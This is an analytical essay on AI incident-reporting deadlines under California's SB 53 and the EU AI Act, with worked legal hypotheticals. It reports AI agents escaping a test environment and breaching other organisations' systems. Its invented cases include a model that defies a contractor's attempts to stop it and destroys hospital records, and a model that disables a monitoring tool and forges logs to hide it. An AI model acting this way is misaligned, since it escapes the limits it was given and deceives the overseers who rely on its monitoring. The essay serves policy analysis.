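# Incident reporting deadlines in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and what they assume about containing harm

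## Correcting AI harms after they happen, and the two laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act both require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can write, program and, increasingly, operate other software with little supervision. Developers have between 24 hours and 15 days to report, depending on the law and the harm. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

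Incident reports are a tool of *ex post* correction, which means dealing with a technology's harms after they appear, through repair, recall, penalties or new rules. The opposite approach is to require approval beforehand, as with new medicines, which a drug company cannot sell until a regulator has judged them safe and effective. Neither law makes a developer wait for official permission to release a model. The EU comes closer, because developers who follow its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, assess a model's risks and report on them before release. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the developer decides whether those risks are acceptable. The Brookings Institution's *What is California's AI safety law?* places SB 53 between pre-approval and pure after-the-fact liability, with disclosure as its main tool.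 Under both laws, a dangerous model can reach the public, and someone then has to correct whatever its developer missed.

### The case for correcting later, and its exception

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known recent defence of this arrangement in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Much of his argument rests on how little a regulator can know in advance. Rules written before a technology is in use guard against harms people have imagined, but also block uses nobody has thought of yet. Most harms that do occur can be repaired by a product recall, a lawsuit from the injured customer, or a change in the law. By then there is evidence about what failed, so the remedy can address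 that failure.

In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress made a version of this argument against SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's AI safety bill, thinks the veto was a mistake. He told Mission Local that in national security nobody waits for an attack before deciding how to respond.

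Bores's comparison shows a weakness in the case for waiting, which depends on the harm being repairable. Some harms are not, since no court can compensate the dead and no company can pay damages beyond what it owns. A company worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent damage beyond $10 billion. Those who favor correcting harms after they happen usually accept this. Thierer, for example, allows for precaution where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

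It is much less settled which AI harms fall under the exception. The clearest candidate is the release or theft of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish theirs, and a witness from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that these developers can no longer revoke access, watch how people use the model or keep its safeguards in place (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A thief who copied unpublished weights would put the developer in much the same position. Many AI harms are far more ordinary, though. If a chatbot misinforms a customer about a refund, for example, a court can put a price on the loss.

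Containment means stopping an ongoing incident from causing further harm. An AI system loose in another company's network can do more damage by day four than it had done by day one, so stopping it on day two prevents harm without any approval scheme. Containment is a form of *ex post* correction, since the event has already begun, but unlike a lawsuit or a new rule, it does very little good if it comes late.

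### The five links

Before anyone can correct anything, several things have to happen in order:

1. An event occurs.
2. Someone detects it.
3. Someone recognises it as the kind of event that developers must report.
4. The developer tells an authority.
5. Somebody acts, whether that is the authority, the developer or a third party who receives a warning.

A reporting deadline governs only the fourth link, reporting. It doesn't limit the time taken by detection or response, which also delay the correction, and whether it limits the time taken by recognition depends on when the clock starts. A developer that needs six weeks to notice an incident and one day to report it has met every deadline in either law, but the authority hears about the incident about six weeks after it happened.

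Detection and recognition did cause trouble in the summer of 2026, and even a one-hour reporting deadline would not have helped. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. The problem here was recognition. A state official testified that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, so no deadline applied. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, its competitor Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. An Anthropic manager told the August hearing that the search found three cases in which the company's models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had nothing to report before the search because it had not detected these cases.

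In California, the office that receives the reports lacks clear powers to make a company change what it is doing, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed its forerunner. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that in between he convened a working group of experts to draft a policy framework for the largest models. The law's opening findings, reproduced in the online AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include a reason for the reporting duty, which is that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge.

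Two thresholds determine whom the law binds, and the first is the amount of computing used to train a model. A *frontier model* is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. The total includes later rounds of training, so a developer can cross the threshold by further training a model that began below it. Because starting the training is enough, the duties can apply before the model is finished.

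The second number is $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than that in the previous calendar year is a *large* frontier developer. Large developers have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but its civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold therefore has a legal duty to report but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for its August hearing, describes the law as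 applying to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. That is correct for the framework requirement but not for incident reporting.

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which has set up a confidential portal that members of the public can also use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES.

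### Whom SB 53 binds in practice

California keeps no public register of frontier developers, and companies seldom publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training of large models, says developers disclosed too little about several models for it to estimate their compute directly, and it has used test results to identify models that might have crossed a compute threshold.

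The resulting accounts disagree. According to Epoch's data on model counts, the first model to cross 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that October that outside analysts placed only a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Brookings states that no current model meets the threshold, which it calls several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but in the same paragraph counts five to eight companies under the law's jurisdiction. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, and the first is false if Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 is even roughly right.

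In the most careful count, the Institute for Law & AI knew of two frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. If that list was complete, only OpenAI could be fined under SB 53 for failing to report an incident in the law's first month.

The list was probably incomplete. The Institute counted only publicly known frontier developers, and in December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework under SB 53 in which it referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves". Only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework. Anthropic may have been acting out of caution or preparing for its next model, but publishing the framework is at least weak evidence that it expected the law's duties for large developers to apply to it.

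At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first remark conflicts with the compute estimates for Grok-3 and OpenAI's models, though she may have had more than the compute threshold in mind. Later in the hearing she listed the compute threshold, the revenue threshold and the law's measures of catastrophic harm (deaths or injuries to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage) as if they were all conditions on the same report, and Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for incidents. But the law has separate tests for which companies it binds and which events it covers, so a company can be a frontier developer for years without having a reportable incident.

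Her second remark is harder to dismiss. When she asked whether any reports had come in through the portal, Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director for homeland security, did not identify any. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the summer's incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure. He also said the office had been briefing frontier developers on their obligations under SB 53, which suggests that Cal OES thinks the law binds more than one company.

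The Institute's count seems to be the latest published. The true number has very likely risen since January, because Epoch AI's trend points to around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, though this is an extrapolation and several of those models would share a developer. A longer list would still leave out some models that matter. DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold in 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, even though US government testing found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's three incidents was not a frontier model either, and asked whether the threshold should be lowered. SB 53 encourages reports about models below the threshold but does not require them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027,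 and must consider, among other factors, whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties, including incident reporting, fall on models with *systemic risk*, whose capabilities or reach mean their failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act has no revenue test and presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The machine imagined above would take about four months to perform that many. The threshold is also less rigid than California's, because a developer can argue that a model above it does not belong in the class, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

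Developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, and the Act directs the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. The regulator, at least, therefore has less need to guess which developers are covered than in California. Developers send incident reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadlines in days come from the Code of Practice.

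The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers to request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Hugging Face breach happened in the month before that date. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so two identical incidents in the autumn of 2026 could have different legal consequences, depending on when each model was released.

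## The deadlines and when they begin to run

Both laws start the deadline when the developer knows certain things about an incident, not when the incident happens, and they differ on what the developer must know. A two-day deadline can therefore produce a later report than a fifteen-day one if the developer learns what starts the two-day deadline late enough.

### Fifteen days from discovery

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets California's main deadline in section 22757.13(c) of the Business and Professions Code. A frontier developer must report to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". Most of the events that the law classes as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

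The 15 days start when the incident is discovered, even if that is long after it occurred. The opening summary of the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection incorrectly gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the correct wording appears later in the document.

The report can be very short. Cal OES's reporting form has to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't require the form to cover what caused the incident or what the developer has done about it. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but it doesn't have to. If it sends one paragraph on day 15 and finds the cause on day 30, this section doesn't require it to tell Cal OES.

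A federal rule could eventually replace these deadlines. Under the codified text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then complies with SB 53 as long as it follows that rule, and any breach of the rule violates SB 53. The federal rule need not require reports to California, so Cal OES could end up relying on the federal government to tell it about incidents.

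### The 24-hour rule

If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to alert the police or another appropriate authority.

SB 53 doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. It is most naturally read as starting them when the developer discovers the danger, which may be later than when it discovers the incident. Suppose a developer learns of an incident on 1 June and realises on 9 June that more people could die. It would have to alert an authority by 10 June, six days before its ordinary report was due.

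The developer itself judges whether the risk is imminent. CalMatters (2025) describes the rule as applying when companies "believe" the risk is imminent, which is probably how it will work in practice, but the statute uses "discovers". A company can only discover a danger that exists, so on a strict reading the rule doesn't yet apply to a developer that thinks deaths are likely but hasn't established it. SB 53 doesn't define "imminent", and it has no test of what a reasonable developer would have realised. The Attorney General could argue in a later penalty case that a large developer had known enough to report the risk, but the 24-hour deadline would have passed long before.

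The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, a category that legislators narrowed in the summer of 2025. In the July version of the bill, the theft of model weights qualified whether or not it had hurt anyone, so a theft that put lives at risk could have triggered an urgent alert before the first injury. Under the enacted wording, the theft must already have resulted in death or bodily injury, so the rule can warn the authorities only about further harm from the stolen weights.

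Sending the alert to the police makes sense if somebody has to act within hours, because officers can clear a building or look for a suspect. A threat involving a pathogen calls for a different agency from a threat to a power station, which is a good reason not to name a single recipient. But the officer who takes the call may know nothing about frontier models, and SB 53 doesn't require the agency that receives the alert to tell Cal OES. The reporting page on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* site has a portal for critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments, but no separate channel for urgent alerts.

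Because the provision ends with the words "as required by law", a developer might also argue that it has to make the disclosure only where some other law already requires one. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would give the rule almost no effect.

### Does the 15-day report still follow?

It isn't clear whether a developer that has alerted the police within 24 hours must still report to Cal OES within 15 days. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the urgent alert replaces the ordinary report. The committee's September summary favors this reading, since it gives the deadline as 15 days *unless* the threat is imminent. So does a legal commentary on LexBlog, which describes the reporting window as "shortened to 24 hours". The law firm Davis Polk (2025) treats Cal OES as the recipient under both deadlines, in which case the question would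 not arise. The enacted text supports that only where Cal OES is the appropriate authority.

The better reading is that the developer must make both the alert and the report. "Subject to" settles which rule prevails when two conflict, and these two don't conflict, because a company can call the police first and file with Cal OES the following week. The section also requires Cal OES to produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. If the alert replaced the report, that summary could leave out the most dangerous incidents because developers had reported them only to a sheriff.

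Confidentiality is another reason to keep incident reports and alerts separate. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES from California's public records law, but the exemption doesn't mention alerts sent to other agencies. Other exemptions, such as the one for police investigation files, may protect them. A cautious developer will send both documents and will probably put less detail in the one for the police.

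### How California arrived at 15 days

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a much shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The clock would have started when the developer learned of the incident or learned enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. The bill also covered events that had only raised the risk of a catastrophe.

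SB 53 changed both the length of the deadline and the point at which it begins to run. The version of 8 July 2025 gave developers 15 days from discovery to report, again to the Attorney General, and set no shorter deadline for any incidents. The 24-hour rule came from amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out for its hearing on 16 July. Those amendments required reports under the rule to go to the appropriate law enforcement authority. By the version of 5 September, ordinary reports went to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General, who kept the power to seek penalties.

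The most likely explanation for the 15-day deadline is political. Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill, and the committee described its successor as taking a "light-touch approach". Giving the reports to an emergency office might suggest that legislators wanted officials to respond to incidents as well as investigate them, but it can't explain the deadline, because the bill already set 15 days when the reports were going to a prosecutor. The shorter list of reportable events can't explain it either. If developers have to report only the most serious incidents, that is a reason for a shorter deadline.

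The two deadlines then stayed in the bill despite concessions that summer, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for outside audits. The July version also required each large developer to publish the steps it would take in an incident, including whom it would notify and when. Because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, a company that promised to notify the state within two days would have had to do so. That provision was also dropped, and the enacted law requires only a description of how the developer approaches "identifying and responding to" incidents.

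New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the 72-hour deadline. In the text that the legislature passed in June 2025, as in SB 1047, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December that she had signed the bill with agreed amendments, she described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The developer's investigation between those two moments could easily take more than 72 hours.

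One incident may fall under both states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), published before Hochul signed the New York bill, notes that the bill covered models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and that SB 53 isn't explicitly limited to Californian companies. A developer that sells across the country would have to meet New York's shorter deadline first, and California's 15 days would matter mainly for events that New York doesn't cover.

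*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026), names Illinois alongside New York as a state whose framework SB 53 inspired. A state that adopts California's framework need not adopt its 15-day deadline, and New York did not.

### The EU's "without undue delay"

The AI Act itself sets no numerical reporting deadline for developers of systemic-risk models. Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

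The numbers are in Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), under which a signatory must send an initial report within

- 2 days, if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days, if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights;
- 10 days, if it led to a person's death;
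- 15 days, if it led to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Each period runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. All four apply except in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

Providers have five times as long to report a death as to report a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines aren't ordered by severity. Their general structure comes from the EU's rules for medical devices, but the order would also make sense if the aim were to learn first about the failures most likely to spread.

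An initial report under the Code must contain much more than a Californian one. The signatory must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, its own response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can leave gaps if it records them. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolution. A developer that finds the cause on day 30 must therefore report it.

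An incident counts as "resolved" once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, even if the harm continues. If a thief still has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't undo that, but after taking those measures it can treat the incident as resolved and stop sending four-weekly updates.

### Developers that have not signed the Code

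The Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Article 55(1)(c) still requires non-signatories to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it sets no fixed number of days. They must also show the Commission that they have another adequate way of complying.

In practice, the Code's deadlines will probably influence what counts as undue delay for all providers, including those that haven't signed it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission based its reporting template of 4 November 2025 on the same part of the Code. A non-signatory that took 30 days to report a death would have to explain why it needed three times as long as the Code allows signatories.

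Adhering to the Code also doesn't conclusively show that a developer has met its obligations under the Act, according to the Code's statement of objectives (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition). If a signatory has a complete report ready on day two but holds it until day ten, it has met the Code's deadline for a death, yet the Commission could still argue that the eight-day wait was an undue delay.

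### The separate schedule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines separate from the Code's. They apply to high-risk AI *systems*, meaning products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure. The company that provides the system, which may be built on someone else's model, has to report to national authorities.

Article 73 generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The Code repeats these three deadlines and adds a 5-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on Article 73 that expressly excludes model developers' duty under Article 55(1)(c), so its advice on timing doesn't settle what "without undue delay" means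 for them.

### Discovering an incident and becoming aware of a model's involvement

A company can notice that something has gone wrong without having discovered a critical safety incident. One kind of incident under SB 53 is a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. To discover one, a company has to know that somebody was hurt or killed, that its model was out of control, and that the loss of control caused the harm. A support worker might have heard about the injury from a customer while an engineer has the model's logs, and neither may have spoken to the lawyer who decides whether the event qualifies.

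SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, or whether an incident counts as discovered only once a lawyer has concluded that it is reportable. It makes more sense to start the clock when the company has the facts, since otherwise it could extend its deadline by delaying the legal opinion. But a company accused of reporting late would argue that the clock started only with that opinion. SB 1047's wording would have made that defence harder, because the clock would have started once the company had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, even if no one had yet reached that conclusion.

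The Code's deadlines usually begin to run earlier. A developer can learn from a customer within an hour that its model was operating a system when the system failed, but may then need weeks to prove that the model caused the failure. The developer can't wait for that proof, because the Code's duty to report also applies where the developer suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood".

Under this wording, if the developer knows about the involvement on Monday but has no reason to suspect causation until Thursday, a two-day deadline expires before the duty arises. Perhaps "involvement" means causal involvement, or perhaps this is one of the exceptional circumstances. *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

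Under both regimes, the deadline starts running later if a developer investigates slowly or doesn't look for incidents. The Code partly addresses this. Signatories commit to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to telling users and other outsiders how to report an incident. A signatory that missed a widely reported incident could be in breach of that commitment before the deadline had started running. The Act's own standard may also help, since the Commission could treat a needlessly slow investigation as undue delay.

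SB 53 has no comparable duty to watch for incidents, beyond the requirement that large developers describe how they identify them. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed an amendment that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The amendment would keep the 15-day deadline, but developers would discover some incidents sooner.

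Late discovery may also mean that a report contains less information. According to act legal's account of the Commission's reasoning, the information showing how an incident developed is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident.

### One incident under both laws

The table sets out the deadlines for a first report.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Clock starts when | Recipient |
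|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Cal OES |
| SB 53, 24-hour rule | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk (natural reading) | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay | Not specified | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
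| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | As above |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| Code of Practice | Other serious harm | 15 days | As above | As above |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | The system's provider becomes aware of the incident | National authorities |

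An invented example shows how far apart the dates can fall. A hospital's IT contractor uses a model, hosted by its developer, to maintain the hospital's servers. On 1 March the model goes beyond its instructions, continues despite the contractor's attempts to stop it, and destroys the patient records and their backups. On 4 March a patient dies because doctors couldn't look up her allergies. The developer is a frontier developer under SB 53 and has signed the Code. The hospital is in California when we apply SB 53 and in France when we apply the AI Act, with all other facts the same.

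Suppose the contractor tells the developer on 2 March what the model did. In France, the developer must report the outage by 4 March. It would have longer if the hospital could restore its records from backups, because the two-day deadline covers only irreversible disruption. The developer learns of the death on 4 March, the day it happens. It must report the death by 14 March if the death is a separate incident, or by 12 March if it belongs to the same incident as the outage, because the ten days then run from 2 March. If the developer files its initial report on 4 March and the incident remains unresolved, it must send an update by 1 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, its final report is due by 19 June.

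In California, the outage alone probably isn't reportable, because nobody has yet died or been injured. The death on 4 March makes it a critical safety incident, assuming that what the model did counts as a loss of control, and the developer has until 19 March to tell Cal OES. If the records are still missing and the developer realises on 4 March that other patients are in immediate danger, it must also alert an appropriate authority by 5 March. Cal OES could hear of the outage 15 days later than the AI Office would in the French case.

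Now suppose the contractor says nothing. On 8 March an engineer at the developer reads about the hospital in the news, checks the logs and sees that the model was working on the servers when they failed. She thinks it was probably responsible, and an internal investigation confirms this on 25 March. Under the Code, the deadline runs from the engineer's suspicion, so the report on the outage is due by 10 March. Under SB 53, the report is due by 23 March if the engineer's finding counts as discovery, and by 9 April if discovery means confirmation. A report on 9 April would reach Cal OES 39 days after the model destroyed the records.

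The delay could also mean the 24-hour rule never applies. By 25 March the hospital has moved its patients or rebuilt their records, so the danger has passed before the investigation uncovers it, and the developer has no imminent risk to disclose.

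## Which events have to be reported

In the hospital example, the outage became reportable in California only after a patient had died. Under most of SB 53's definition, a developer has nothing to report until somebody gets hurt. The AI Act also defines reportable events by the harm they lead to, but the Code of Practice adds cybersecurity breaches, even if they hurt no one.

### Critical safety incidents under SB 53

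Section 22757.11(d) of the law that the California Legislature enacted lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

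Only SB 53's deception provision can apply before anyone is harmed. Theft or loss of control has to be reported if it injures even one person, however slightly. The law doesn't define loss of control.

Secondary sources disagree about whether property damage counts in the theft provision. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes the provision as covering death, bodily injury or property damage. The confusion probably arises because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. The Labor Code definition includes property damage, but it only helps determine which employees the law protects as whistleblowers. The Business and Professions Code definition, which governs reports to Cal OES, leaves it out, so a theft of weights that led to $900 million of damage and no injuries would not be reportable.

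Property damage counts only on a much larger scale, through the definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

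- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The requirement that nobody be overseeing the model can exclude very damaging attacks. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack a power company, checks each step and causes $2 billion of damage. The model had human oversight and obeyed its user, so on the plain wording this isn't a catastrophic risk, and the developer probably has nothing to report. The same would be true if the attack caused a blackout that killed 100 people, unless the gang had stolen the weights. The Attorney General might argue that a model evades its developer's control when it does what the developer has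 forbidden, but in this case the gang evaded that control, not the model.

SB 53 also leaves unclear how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause before it becomes an incident. Gomez and colleagues treat the 50 casualties and the $1 billion as thresholds for reporting. This is the natural reading, since a risk materializes when the feared event happens, but the provision refers only to "harm". If a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and three people die, the risk has arguably materialized in part. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally, which favors the broader reading. A cautious developer would therefore report the three deaths.

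The deception provision doesn't apply to deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers deliberately place models in situations that invite deception, and without this exclusion a successful experiment could become a reportable incident. The exclusion affects only the deception provision, and only tests designed to bring deception out, so it is much narrower than Mission Local suggests in describing SB 53's reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. If a model disables its monitoring during a test of its coding ability, the developer can't rely on the exclusion.

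### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Under point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, a serious incident is an event involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, that results directly or indirectly in one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
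- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act sets no minimum number of victims, and a single hospital stay may be enough to require a report. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay as serious harm to health. That guidance is for high-risk systems, but it interprets the same definition, so a model developer would need a good reason to read the definition differently.

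Infringements of fundamental rights are a partial exception to the rule that harm must occur before an event has to be reported, because breaking the legal obligation is enough to require a report. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers can apply this category in practice. Somebody would first have to list the relevant obligations and work out how a breach of each would show up in a developer's data.

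The Code's addition, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the chapter's glossary, weights are exfiltrated when an unauthorised actor or the model itself accesses them or transfers them from secure storage, even if nobody then uses them.

The Code may not be able to add to the Act's list. Under the Code's glossary, definitions in Article 3 of the Act take priority, and Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity. A signatory could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that have also led to one of the Act's four harms. On this reading, the cybersecurity category would still shorten the deadline from 15 days to five for a cyberattack that seriously damaged property. But the reference to weights would have little effect, because copying a file seldom injures anyone or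 damages anything by itself. The Code is also meant to be interpreted purposively, with a focus on reducing systemic risk, so the better reading is that signatories have promised to report the theft itself.

### Systems and models

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act covers incidents involving an AI system, but Article 55 places the reporting duty on providers of models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and a model is the trained component inside it. On a strict reading, a model's provider has to report only when something has gone wrong with a system that contains the model. That system may belong to another company, whose records the provider can't see.

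In practice this will often make no difference. The Act's definition of a system is broad enough to include a model that runs as an agent on its developer's own network. The Code covers much of what remains, because its test is whether the *model's* involvement led to the harm. But stolen weights stored on a thief's disk aren't a system, and a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that no system had failed. A court might well be unsympathetic to a general argument of this kind, because Article 55 would achieve little if model providers could avoid it by citing the word "system".

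Incidents involving unreleased models may fall outside Article 55, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories to the Code, however, commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, which under the Code's recitals includes development before release.

### Four hard cases

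The developer in each of these invented cases is a frontier developer under SB 53, provides a systemic-risk model in the EU and has signed the Code.

**Stolen weights.** A thief copies the model's weights on 1 May, and the developer finds out on 3 May, before anyone has been harmed. California doesn't require a report yet. If the thief uses the model in June in an attack that injures someone, the developer must report within 15 days of discovering that the theft led to the injury. It may never discover this, because it can't monitor the thief's copy. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report by 8 May. If it hadn't signed the Code, it would probably have to report only if the theft counted as serious harm to its own property, and the Act doesn't define property.

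Suppose a developer finds in its logs that its model gave a user expert-level help with making a nerve agent. The user has closed the account, and nobody knows whether he followed the advice. This could well be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the developer has no duty to report it to Cal OES because no harm has resulted. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the developer to warn the police that a user may be making a weapon, although most companies presumably would. The developer would have to report to Cal OES if an attack followed and it discovered that its model had contributed.

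The discovery isn't reportable under the EU's incident rules either, since none of the Act's four harms has occurred and weapons advice isn't a cybersecurity breach. But the AI Office might still learn of it later through the Model Report, in which a signatory must explain before release why it considers the model's risks acceptable. If the discovery materially undermines that explanation, the signatory must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

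Suppose a model doing routine engineering for its developer switches off a monitoring tool and forges log entries to hide this, and an engineer notices on 10 May. SB 53 requires a report by 25 May if the conduct demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. One argument for reporting is that the developer relies on the same monitoring to catch more dangerous conduct. The developer might argue that the model was only removing an obstacle to an ordinary task, and that this has no bearing on whether it could contribute to 50 deaths. SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is material, so the developer has a good deal of discretion.

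In the EU, the deception alone creates no duty to report. If the model also copied its weights out of secure storage, the Code's five-day deadline would apply.

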